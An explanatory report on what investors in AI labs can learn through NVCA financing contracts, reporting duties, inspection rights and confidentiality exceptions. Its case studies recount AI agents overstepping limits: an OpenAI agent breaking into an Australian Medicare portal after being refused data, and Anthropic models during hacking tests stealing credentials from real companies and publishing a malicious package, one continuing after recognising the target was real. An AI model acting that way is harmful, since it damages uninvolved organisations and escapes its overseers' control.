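# Contractual information rights of investors in private AI labs

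## Financing documents, safety records and the three labs

Contractual information rights are promises that a private company makes to its investors to send them certain documents or let them inspect others. A company with shares on a US stock exchange must file regular public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A private company usually files no such reports, so its investors depend on the rights they negotiated when they bought their shares, what their board representatives learn, and the records that corporate law lets stockholders inspect.

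Most of the information investors bargain for is financial: accounts, a budget and a count of the shares. This covers most of what an investor in a restaurant chain needs to worry about. It covers less at an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, because some of the worst risks to the investment start outside the accounts. If a model is good at breaking into other companies' computers, the lab's testers will probably know before anyone in finance does, and they will probably have written it down. Whether an investor can read what they wrote depends first on the documents the investor signed.

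### How a private company sells preferred stock

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. For example, if the company is sold, preferred stockholders typically get their money back before common stockholders receive anything. Each sale of preferred stock is called a financing round. The company and a lead investor first agree on a term sheet, which sets out the main terms in a few pages. Lawyers then draft the full contracts, the company files a new charter, everyone signs, and the investors pay.

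The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture investors, publishes templates for financing documents. *NVCA Forms*, a guide to them by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, lists six core documents: the term sheet, the charter, the stock purchase agreement, the investors' rights agreement, the voting agreement, and an agreement on first refusal and co-sale. The last deals with holders who want to sell their shares and has little bearing on information rights.

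The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document. It sets the powers, preferences and special rights of each class of stock, as the notes to NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* explain. It also normally contains investors' vetoes over company decisions, in clauses called protective provisions. According to Gesmer Updegrove, the charter is the only financing document that the company files with a government agency, so outsiders can get a copy. The other contracts stay private unless a lawsuit or a stock-market listing makes them public. Those contracts grant the information rights, which makes the rights harder to study.

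The stock purchase agreement is the contract of sale, which fixes the price and the number of shares. It also contains the company's representations, which are statements of fact about itself that the company vouches for once, when the investor pays. Representations can cover much more than finances. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* describes a new one in which the company confirms that it does no work covered by federal limits on American investment in China-linked semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.

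Investors can also pay for a round in instalments. In Foley & Lardner's example, an investor pays $5 million of a $10 million round at the start and the other $5 million only once the company reaches $10 million in annual recurring revenue. An investor who has not yet paid the second instalment has a reason to ask for proof that the company met the target, and some leverage to get it.

The investors' rights agreement is the main document for the years after the purchase. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* lists its usual contents: information rights, registration rights (which let investors have their shares registered with the SEC for public sale), the right to buy into later rounds, and various promises by the company. The main reporting and inspection rights go to "major investors", who hold at least a set number of shares, so signing the agreement does not by itself bring much information.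 The template leaves that number blank. An investor may count shares held by its affiliates, such as sister funds under the same manager, toward the number.

The template's purchase agreement makes closing depend on the signing of the investors' rights agreement, so an investor who wants an unusual right has the bargaining power to ask for it before paying. Under the template, earlier investors who hold enough shares to amend the old agreement replace it entirely in a later round and accept the new rights in place of the old ones, so a right won in one round can disappear in the next.

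The voting agreement requires the stockholders who sign it to vote for directors whom particular investors or groups have the right to choose. It gives investors no right to documents, but it can indirectly add greatly to what they learn, because an investor who can choose a director has someone present when management reports to the board.

A side letter is a separate agreement between the company and one investor, giving that investor rights the others do not have. One common form is the management rights letter, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as covering access to the company's management and information. Mosier of Gesmer Updegrove notes that lawyers often simply call it a side letter. Sometimes the right to send a board observer (a representative who attends board meetings without a vote) appears only in a side letter, and NVCA warns drafters to check that any differences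 in such terms between investors are intentional. Side letters can also take rights away. A foreign investor that wants to avoid a US national security review may sign one confirming that it will have no observer, whatever the main contracts provide.

### The templates and the size of the round

NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* are free to download. The association last revised them on 2 October 2025, when it issued new versions of the charter, the stock purchase agreement, the investors' rights agreement, the voting agreement and the agreement on first refusal and co-sale. NVCA describes its own documents as "the gold standard in the industry". Foley & Lardner says, more modestly, that venture deals commonly use them as a starting point or benchmark.

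The law firm Fox Rothschild, writing about an earlier edition, described the templates as baseline agreements that the parties tailor for each deal, keeping or striking out alternatives in square brackets. In the current investors' rights agreement, the bracketed terms include monthly accounts and the whole clause on board observers, both of which matter a good deal for investors' access to information. Footnotes explain to each party what the other side will probably want. According to one, most large venture funds will expect the company to exempt them by name from the definition of a competitor. Two companies could therefore both follow the template and give their investors quite different access.

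Large rounds leave still more to negotiation. Foley & Lardner's example is a $10 million round. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame* based on *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI's round was about 12,000 times as large as the example. An investor putting in billions has its own lawyers and doesn't need to accept a standard form, while a lab with more willing buyers than shares can offer less than the standard form. The size of a round alone therefore doesn't show whether investors got more or less than the standard terms. The templates are good evidence of what American venture lawyers treat as normal, but weak evidence of what any particular lab signed, which only the lab's own documents can show.

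### Three kinds of safety record

None of the core documents has a standard heading for AI safety, so the discussion below uses invented examples throughout of three kinds of record that an investor might want to see.

Model test results are what a lab finds when it checks a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. For example, a score sheet might show that a new model, with its safeguards switched off, completed 12 of 40 hacking exercises, while the previous model completed 3.

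An incident log is a dated list of things that went wrong. One entry might record that an AI agent (a model working on a task by itself) reached a computer outside its test network, and that an engineer cut the connection forty minutes later.

A record of internal safety disagreement shows that people inside the lab differed over a risk. An example would be an email in which a safety researcher asks to delay a release by a month because the tests are unfinished, along with the head of product's reply refusing the delay.

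Some of these records are harder for a company to share than others. Labs publish some test results when they release a model. A full incident log is more sensitive because it may name customers or describe security holes that are still open. The email exchange is the hardest to share because it would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer and its writers weren't writing for outsiders.

Even outsiders with far more technical knowledge than most investors lack much of this information. TheWrap reported that at a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned whether either OpenAI or Anthropic fully understands the other's safety practices. He has a competitor's reasons to say so, but his remark is a fair indication of how little information leaves each company.

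The same facts can also sit at three levels inside a company. Working files are what staff produce in the course of the job. Management reports are the summaries that executives use to run the company. Board materials are the minutes of the board and its committees, plus the papers that directors receive. The invented examples might look like this at each level:

| Safety record | Working files | Management reports | Board materials |
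|---|---|---|---|
| Model test results | Transcripts and scores for all 40 exercises | A two-page summary for the executives deciding on release | One slide giving the overall risk rating |
| Incident log | Automatic alerts, engineers' messages, the log entry itself | A monthly count of incidents, with the serious ones described | A paragraph in a committee's papers, if the case was serious enough |
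| Internal safety disagreement | The emails between the researcher and the head of product | A memo setting out the case for and against delay | A line in the minutes noting that directors discussed the release date, or nothing |

Information loses detail as it passes from researchers to management to the board, because someone at each step chooses what to keep. Disagreement is probably the easiest to lose. Once management has settled an argument, the board paper tends to present the decision and may reduce the researcher's objection to a sentence about risks considered.

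Whether an investor can see a record often depends on the level of the company at which it is held. A board observer under NVCA's template receives copies of what the company gives its directors, subject to exceptions, and gets nothing from the levels below. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records, but since March 2025 it has defined those records by a closed list, made up mostly of formal papers such as board minutes. In both cases a company can keep a test result from investors without refusing a request, by leaving the result out of the board's papers. If a director insists on seeing the full test report and the company supplies it, an observer can ordinarily expect to receive it too.

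The template's inspection clause covers a company's "books of account and records" regardless of who inside the company has read them, so on its face it includes working files. But the company has the right to withhold records it considers confidential, and few records at an AI lab are more confidential than working files.

### Where the three labs stand

Of the three labs considered here, only OpenAI is still a private company, the kind whose contracts have been described so far. On 8 June 2026 it announced, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), that it had confidentially filed a draft of the form a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI set no date for a listing and gave as a reason for waiting that some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. By 1 December 2026, Exame reported, OpenAI was working towards a listing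 in the first half of 2027 while still trying to complete a private round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had earlier hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Investors who are reluctant to buy are in a better position to ask for concessions, including information, though nothing in the report indicates that they asked for safety records.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its offering raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and those with more than 0.5% for up to a year, with some exceptions. Many investors who bought in before the listing therefore still own their shares, but under the template the listing would have ended their contractual information rights.

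Anthropic's ordinary stockholders also lack the votes to give themselves better access to information. The co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to guard the company's mission, holds another share that elects four of the seven directors.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no longer has outside investors of its own. His rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI's parent on 2 February 2026, a date that Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* takes from the prospectus, and SpaceX listed on 12 June. Anyone who wants xAI's safety records as an investor must now approach SpaceX, where Musk holds roughly 85% of the voting power, as KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reported. The state of incorporation matters as well. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) identifies it as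 a Texas corporation, so a stockholder who demands to see its books does so under Texas law and cannot rely on Delaware's Section 220.

Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI runs its business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private markets, describes Anthropic's duty as balancing its mission against shareholder returns. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit, but the company writes the statement itself, and this requirement does not cover the test results or emails behind it.

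An investor who wants safety records needs a right that covers them, whether from a contract, a board seat or a statute. For each, the relevant questions are who may ask, what they may ask for and what the company may refuse.

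## Financial reports and the annual budget

Section 3.1 of NVCA's template investors' rights agreement requires a company to send its major investors a fixed set of financial documents, whether or not anyone asks for them. The October 2025 text sets these deadlines:

| Document | Deadline | Optional terms |
|---|---|---|
| Annual statements | 180 days after the year ends | An audit; a comparison with the previous year and the budget |
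| Quarterly statements | 45 days after the quarter ends | A statement of stockholders' equity |
| Quarterly share count | 45 days after the quarter ends | None |
| Monthly statements | 30 days after the month ends | The whole item |
| Approved annual budget | "As soon as practicable", with no limit in days | A date by which the company must prepare it |

The annual statements are the fullest and consist of a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes), an income statement (what it earned and spent), a cash flow statement and a statement of stockholders' equity. They must follow GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. The audit is optional, and a footnote suggests a shorter deadline, such as 120 days, for companies without one. Mancero (2022) writes in *Founder Cheatsheet*, a guide for company founders, that lead investors typically start to require an audit at the Series B round, which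 follows the seed and Series A rounds. From then on, they also commonly want an officer, such as the chief financial officer, to certify that the statements are fair.

The optional comparison with the budget could be the most useful part for an investor interested in safety, because it requires the company to explain any material difference between its budget and its actual results. If a lab budgeted $50 million for investigating incidents and spent $200 million, an investor with this clause might get an explanation, while other investors might not see the two figures side by side.

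Quarterly and monthly statements are unaudited, and the company may leave out some of the notes that explain the figures. The share count only lets investors work out what percentage of the company they own. If the company has subsidiaries, it must provide figures for the whole group and for each company in it, so a lab that put its safety testing in a subsidiary would have to show that subsidiary's costs.

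Some investors bargain for more than this list. Mancero describes a catch-all right to any other information the investor reasonably requests about the company's business and prospects, except trade secrets and legally privileged material. She also mentions promises to update investors on material lawsuits and regulatory matters. Section 3.1 contains neither. An investor who was promised such updates would probably learn of a government inquiry into a safety incident well before it appeared in the annual accounts.

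### Who counts as a major investor

According to a footnote in the template, the parties should set the major investor threshold at a number of shares high enough to spare the company burdensome reporting, but low enough that investors who need information can get it. They can also set a separate, lower threshold for financial reports, for example at the number of shares held by the smallest venture fund. According to Mancero, the threshold is usually $1 million to $2 million in a seed round and rises as the company raises more money.

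At an AI lab's valuation, the share threshold can exclude even investors who put in hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a fund invests $500 million in a lab worth $500 billion, giving it 0.1% of the lab. If the lab has one billion shares, each costs $500 and the fund holds one million of them. The fund would receive everything in Section 3.1 if the threshold were 500,000 shares, but none of it if the threshold were five million. A new investor would have to put in $2.5 billion to meet the higher threshold.

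The threshold is set in shares rather than dollars, so early investors can meet it with less money. Someone who bought a million shares at $10 each has the same right to reports as the fund that paid fifty times as much. If the share price later rises to $1,250, a new investor who puts in $500 million gets only 400,000 shares, too few to meet even the lower threshold unless the parties reset it in the new round.

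An investor below the threshold keeps only the right to ask once a quarter for a count of the company's shares, and the company must answer within 15 days.

### Who approves the budget

Under the template, the company prepares a budget and business plan for the coming year, broken down by month. The board may revise them before approving them. The company must then send the approved version to its major investors, who have no right to approve the budget themselves.

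Investors also have no right to drafts of the budget, where a disagreement over safety spending would appear. If a lab's head of safety asks for 300 staff, management proposes 250 and the board approves 200, investors receive a budget for 200 that doesn't show the two higher figures.

The business plan could be more informative than the figures if it described which models the lab intends to release and when. But the template requires only that the budget and plan include monthly financial statements, so a company can comply with very little text. Investors may also get the budget late. An optional phrase requires the company to prepare it at least 30 days before the year starts, but according to a footnote, boards often see it only after the year has begun.

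Investors can negotiate a stronger version, in which board approval of the budget must include the vote of a director chosen by the preferred stockholders. That director can then block the budget even if every other director votes for it. Morrison Foerster's *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), a law firm's survey of venture terms in different countries, calls rights like this "backdoor" approvals because they sit outside the main list of decisions that need investors' consent. According to the survey, NVCA's documents offer budget approval by such a director as an option, though NVCA removed several other backdoor rights in October 2024. The current Section 3.1 requires only the board's approval. These rights are fairly common in Israel and customary in mainland China.

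A director with this veto could refuse to approve a lab's budget until management explained why it had cut spending on model testing. However, the explanation would go first to the director, and the investor would still have no contractual right to the test results.

A weaker arrangement gives the investor only a right to comment. Under NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), an investor without a director on the board may consult with and advise management on the proposed annual operating plans. Management must meet with the investor but does not have to follow the advice.

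### How a safety problem could reach the accounts

A safety problem appears in financial statements only if it costs money or might do so later. The statements don't include a model's test scores or a researcher's objection to a release.

Spending is the simplest sign of a lab's safety work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents in which its models did things nobody intended. The review uses about 7,000 specialised chips. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now goes to improving alignment, which means getting models to act as their users intend.

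The review alone costs more than $180 million a year at that rate. That is large enough to justify its own line in a budget, but it is less than 0.2% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in 2026, so a company of that size could easily include it in a general line for computing. The template doesn't require a separate line for safety. Even where a company provides one, investors learn how much it spends on safety but little about the results, since testing a model that completes 12 of 40 hacking exercises costs about as much as testing one that completes 3.

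A possible lawsuit can leave a clearer trace. Accountants call a situation that may lead to a loss, depending on what happens later, a loss contingency. PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), a page from the US regulator of auditors, reproduces the original test for reporting one. The test sorts possible losses by likelihood:

- A loss is probable if the event that would confirm it is likely to occur. The company must record the loss as an expense if it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can't, it must disclose the matter.
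- A loss is reasonably possible if the chance is more than remote but less than likely. The company must disclose what the matter is and either estimate the loss or state that it can't.
- A loss is remote if the chance is slight. The company generally has to report nothing.

KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) gives the same definition of a contingency from the current rules. These rules apply to all entities, so a private lab that reports under GAAP must follow them. According to the summary in Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*, companies must disclose a contingency unless the likelihood of a loss is remote.

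Suppose a lab's agent deletes a customer's database and the customer sues for $30 million. The lab's lawyers think it will probably pay $10 million and could lose the full amount. The lab records an expense of $10 million, often called a legal provision, and discloses the other $20 million as a possible further loss. Recording the expense puts the cost in the period when the damage happened but, as KPMG points out, doesn't set aside any cash. An investor reading the accounts would learn that something went wrong and roughly what it might cost, but probably not why the agent did it or whether the lab's testers had anticipated it.

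The test is weaker when a possible claimant has shown no awareness of a claim. The company then needs to disclose it only if a claim is probable and there is a reasonable possibility of a bad outcome. In the accounting text's example, a company suspects that it has infringed a patent, but the owner shows no sign of knowing. If the company judges that the owner probably won't make a claim, it can leave the matter out of its accounts. The exception presumably exists so that companies don't have to alert people who might sue them. It also makes an AI lab's accounts less likely to include a breach that the victim missed than one the victim complained about.

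A company closes its books on the last day of a period but issues the statements weeks later, and it may learn of a loss in between. It records the loss in that period if the cause came before the closing date, even though it found out afterwards. If the cause came later, the company leaves the loss out of that period's figures, but it may need to add a note about the event if omitting it would make the statements misleading.

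All this depends heavily on the notes, where most contingencies appear. ACC (2005), the association of in-house lawyers, taught in training slides that companies must disclose material contingencies in interim statements even if nothing significant has changed since the year end. Forvis Mazars' *Quarterly Financial Reporting Update Q4 2025* (2025) summarises a more recent change to the standards, which gathers the rules on interim disclosure in one place for all entities that issue interim statements under GAAP. But the template contract allows quarterly statements to omit notes that GAAP would require, so an investor who wants to hear about contingencies every quarter needs to get that exception removed. The template makes no such exception for annual statements, although Mancero describes deals that do.

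### The Medicare portal breach

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how these rules might work. The dates below assume the template's deadlines and a financial year ending in December. OpenAI's contracts may have different terms, and the dates do not account for the template's clause on suspending reports before a listing.

On 18 June, in an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent had to research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents released in parliament, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a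 small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The parliamentary documents show that its security team had written it up by 12 August, Australian time. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, at an inbox for tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

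Under the template, statements for the second quarter would have been due on 14 August, two or three days after OpenAI learned of the breach. If OpenAI had sent them a week early, it would not yet have known about the breach. Major investors would have received figures for revenue, spending, cash and debts, and a share count. The cost of running the agent would have been included somewhere in the spending on computing. The statements would not have covered the cost of the review that found the breach, because OpenAI began that review after the quarter had ended, following its agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

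The statements would almost certainly not have mentioned the breach. It took place before the quarter ended on 30 June, so any loss from it would have belonged to that quarter. But the Australian government didn't know about the breach on 14 August, so OpenAI would have had to disclose a possible claim only if it thought a claim was probable and a bad outcome reasonably possible. Kwon later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If the company already planned to send that email, it had some reason to expect a reaction, but a large claim for damages was unlikely because the agent had seen only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Even if the accounting rules had required a note, the template would have let the company leave it out.

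The July attack on Hugging Face happened after the second quarter closed, so OpenAI would not have recorded a loss from it in that quarter's statements. The statements might have needed a note on later events if the possible loss was large enough that omitting it would mislead readers, but the template's exception for notes could also have allowed OpenAI to leave this one out.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach in September, before third-quarter statements fell due on 14 November. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that it might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Because the breach was public, the company could no longer rely on the exception for claims that nobody knows about. A taskforce was also considering whether anyone had committed a crime, and according to the accounting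 text, government investigations often lead to private claims.

Even so, a note in the accounts was far from certain. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, any compensation might well be too small to matter to the accounts. The breach was useful to an investor mainly as a sign of how OpenAI's agents behave when a website refuses them access and how long the company takes to report a breach, neither of which the accounting test measures.

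The audited annual statements, with their full notes, would not be due until 29 June 2027, more than a year after the breach. Investors could read about the breach sooner in almost 100 pages of the Australian government's emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November 2026.

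## The contractual right to inspect the company

Major investors receive financial reports automatically but have to request anything else, such as the file on a particular incident. Section 3.2 of NVCA's template gives each major investor a right to inspect the company at the investor's own expense. According to Mancero, investors can use this right at any time while the agreement is in effect, and companies and lead investors rarely negotiate over it.

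### What an investor may ask for

An investor may visit the company's properties, examine its "books of account and records", and discuss its affairs, finances and accounts with its officers. The request must be reasonable, and the inspection takes place during normal business hours.

Visits are probably the least useful of these at an AI lab. An investor visiting a factory can see whether the machines are running. The right covers only the company's own properties, however, and much of a lab's equipment may sit in buildings that belong to someone else. Anthropic relies on large cloud providers for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the address Anthropic's prospectus gives for its principal executive offices is a San Francisco mail drop.

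The right to examine records could be much more useful, since, read literally, it covers working files. But the template doesn't define records, so a company could argue that the phrase means only accounting records and their supporting papers, though the words "and records" would then add little. The clause also doesn't mention copies, whereas the template elsewhere describes the statutory right under Section 220 as including "copies and extracts". A company could therefore insist that an investor using Section 3.2 read the documents on site and take notes.

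Officers are the senior people a company formally appoints, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer. A safety researcher who asked for a release to be delayed is probably not one of them. The company must let the investor talk to its officers, but the clause does not require an officer to answer a particular question.

The October 2025 text also requires that the investor inspect only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. The April 2024 edition, NVCA (2024), had no such limit. An investor asking about safety can usually meet this requirement, since a serious incident can reduce the value of the shares. An investor who wanted the log in order to publish it could not. A fund that wanted to compare the lab with another one it was considering buying into would be a harder case, because that decision concerns a different investment.

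NVCA also dropped the optional catch-all right to other information that was in the 2024 text. An investor who signs the current template unchanged must therefore rely on the inspection right for any information outside the fixed list of financial reports.

### What the company may refuse

Under the 2025 text, the company does not have to create new information or materials. If an investor asks how often a lab's agents accessed outside computers this year and nobody has counted, the lab doesn't have to count. The investor could ask to see the log and count the incidents itself. But if the lab keeps few records of its safety problems, there won't be much for the investor to inspect.

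The company may also withhold information if sharing it would harm attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. The company could lose that protection by showing a lawyer's advice to an investor. Privilege generally covers the communication and not the facts in it, so an engineer's ordinary log entry doesn't become privileged because someone emailed a copy to the legal department. A memo that lawyers commissioned to advise on a possible lawsuit is much more likely to be privileged.

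Trade secrets are another exception. Broadly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A lab's private set of hacking exercises might qualify, since a competitor could use them to test or train its own models. The score alone, 12 out of 40, is harder to call a trade secret.

The exception for "confidential information" is much wider than any of these. The template doesn't define the term, which in ordinary use could include almost anything a company keeps private, whether or not a competitor would pay for it. The score sheet, the log entry and the researcher's email would all qualify. So would most of the company's ledgers, so a literal reading would leave investors with almost no right to examine the books. An investor would argue that the parties can't have meant that. The company could reply that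 the template's clause on board observers uses the narrower phrase "highly confidential information", and that the drafters would have used it here too if they had wanted a narrower exception.

The investor's best reply is that it has already promised, in Section 3.5 of the same agreement, to keep the company's confidential information secret. Mancero says the exception does not apply to material covered by a non-disclosure agreement. If a contract included that limit, the exception would have almost no effect on an investor who had signed Section 3.5. But neither the 2024 nor the 2025 template includes it. The promise of secrecy also has a purpose without that limit, because Section 3.1 requires the company to send out its financial statements, with no exception for confidential information.

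The company may withhold information only if it "reasonably and in good faith" considers the information secret or confidential. Good faith means the company honestly holds this view, and "reasonably" means a sensible company could hold it on the same facts. An investor might challenge the company's good faith if an email showed that management refused a request in order to avoid embarrassment, or challenge the reasonableness of a refusal if the company had already published the information.

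However, this standard only covers whether the information is confidential. The company doesn't have to show that sharing the information would do any harm, or weigh the harm against the investor's need. A company that has kept its incident log private can therefore easily refuse to show it. The investor can still ask for the log with the sensitive lines blacked out, because the exception covers information rather than whole documents. The company might answer that a redacted copy is new material, which it doesn't have to create.

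### Two signed agreements

Agreements that companies filed before listing, such as those of BETA Technologies and BillionToOne, show how far a real contract can depart from the template. BETA, which makes electric aircraft, signed its *Amended and Restated Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) on 26 September 2025, and it appeared in an SEC filing three days later. BillionToOne, a genetic testing company, signed its agreement in May 2024. Law Insider reproduces the text as *Amended and Restated Investors’ Rights Agreement*.

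| Agreement | What the company may withhold, besides privileged material | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| NVCA template, October 2025 | Trade secrets; confidential information; anything it would have to create | Reasonable and in good faith |
| BETA, September 2025 | Trade secrets under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act; anything it would break the law by sharing | Reasonable and in good faith |
| BillionToOne, May 2024 | Trade secrets or "similar confidential information"; under a separate clause, technical and patient data | Good faith only for trade secrets and similar information |

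Some of BETA's investors got a much stronger right than the template offers, because their agreement has no exception for confidential information. An AI lab that signed the same wording could still withhold its private test questions. It would struggle to withhold a log entry recording that someone had left a test machine connected to the internet, since that fact is embarrassing but of little use to a competitor. BETA gave this right only to GE Aerospace, Fidelity, TPG and an arm of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, along with their related funds or affiliates.

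In BillionToOne's agreement, the word "similar" suggests that confidential information has to resemble a trade secret before the company can withhold it. But the company only has to believe this in good faith, so an honest refusal would probably stand even if it were unreasonable. The agreement also bars every investor from non-public information needed to develop or test the company's genetic testing platform, except financial information about its performance. An AI lab that adapted this clause to its models could refuse many requests for test results without relying on the confidentiality exception.

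Two agreements are too few to show what is usual, and both come from companies that later went public. But they show that parties sometimes change a clause that Mancero describes as fairly standard, and that a few words can determine whether an investor sees an incident log.

### Which investors the company may turn away

An optional phrase in Section 3.2 lets the company refuse an investor whom its board has reasonably determined to be a competitor. The template defines a competitor as anyone who engages, directly or indirectly, in the company's line of business. It leaves a blank for the parties to describe that business.

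A financial fund does not count as a competitor if it and its affiliates hold less than 20% of any competing company and have no right to choose any of that company's directors. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December 2026, a 20% stake would cost $250 billion. A fund that invests in several labs is therefore much more likely to lose this exemption by getting a board seat at one of them than by buying too many shares.

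The exemption doesn't help technology companies that invest in labs. Amazon had put $13 billion into Anthropic by the time the lab listed, according to NDTV Profit, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, is also a large shareholder. Both develop competing models, and neither is a financial fund. Under the template, either company would need the agreement to exempt it by name or the board to choose not to treat it as a competitor.

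Signed agreements also differ in whether and how they exclude competitors. At BillionToOne, at least one director chosen by the preferred stockholders must agree that an investor is a competitor, which makes it harder for management to use the exclusion against an inconvenient investor. BETA's inspection clause has no competitor exclusion, so GE Aerospace can inspect the company even though it arguably meets the agreement's definition of a competitor, which includes any company that makes aircraft systems.

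An optional clause in the template bars the company from giving foreign investors "material non-public technical information", even voluntarily. The term comes from the rules on national security reviews of foreign investment. Access to such information can lead to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), so a foreign investor that wants to avoid a review may agree to go without the information.

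The template's clause might affect state investors such as GIC, which describes itself as the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves (GIC, 2026) and was one of six firms that co-led Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026. If Anthropic had used the clause, GIC could have received accounts and budgets but perhaps not safety records. A footnote in the template says the term may be unclear and suggests limiting foreign investors to financial information instead. A model's score on a hacking test shows what the model can do but not how to build it, so the score might fall outside the ban. A full transcript of the model's methods would be riskier to share, and a cautious lab would probably withhold both.

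BETA's agreement contains the same ban. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which lets the board give written approval for a foreign investor to have wider access and treats the Qatari fund more favourably than other foreign investors.

### What the investor may do with the answer

Section 3.5 requires investors to keep confidential information secret and to use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. This requirement doesn't cover information that is already public, that they worked out independently, or that they properly received from someone else.

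An investor may show the information to lawyers, accountants and consultants if it reasonably needs their help to monitor the investment. A fund with no technical staff could therefore hire a specialist to read a test transcript. The investor may also pass information to its own partners in the ordinary course of business, and to a possible buyer of its shares who accepts the same duty of secrecy. The template doesn't stop that buyer from being a competitor, but a footnote suggests adding a ban.

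If a law or a court order requires disclosure, the investor must promptly notify the company and take reasonable steps to disclose as little as possible. The contract has no exception for warning people. Suppose an investor learns from a log that a lab's agent broke into a hospital's network and that the hospital doesn't know. The investor can press the lab to tell the hospital, or decline to invest more. But unless the law requires a report, telling the hospital or a newspaper would break the contract. Whistleblower laws may protect some reports to the government.

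The limit on use is harder to enforce. A fund manager who has read one lab's incident log can't forget it when deciding whether to invest in another. BETA Technologies accepts in its agreement that its lead investors may back competitors, and holds them liable only for unauthorised disclosure of its information.

### A hypothetical request for Anthropic's incident log

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The facts below come from that report. The request is hypothetical and assumes that Anthropic had signed the October 2025 template with its optional clauses and no other changes. Its actual contracts may differ.

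In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
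- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then stole.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had found all three by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July.

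Inspection would have been of little use before 23 July. The transcripts existed, but an investor would have had to know which six runs to ask for. Anthropic knew about the incidents for six days before it published its account. An investor could have asked for the log during those six days, but would have had no reason to.

Suppose a US fund writes to Anthropic on 31 July. The fund holds enough shares to be a major investor and has no stake in another lab. It asks for the internal log of the three incidents, all six transcripts, Anthropic's emails with Irregular about internet access, and a table of every similar event since January.

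The fund would meet the basic conditions. It has an obvious reason to monitor its investment, since the affected organisations might sue, and its inspection right would still exist. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June. The template lets a company suspend its financial reports around such a filing, but not inspections, which would have ended only with the listing in November.

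Anthropic could refuse to produce the table if it didn't already have one. It could also say that Irregular's network logs were not Anthropic's records, although any copies in Anthropic's files would be. It would probably refuse to share the log, the transcripts and the emails on grounds of confidentiality, because they might identify the victims, reveal weaknesses that the victims hadn't yet fixed, and show how Anthropic tests its models. The company had already said publicly that it couldn't release more transcripts for now, to protect the organisations. Any legal advice about the incidents would be privileged.

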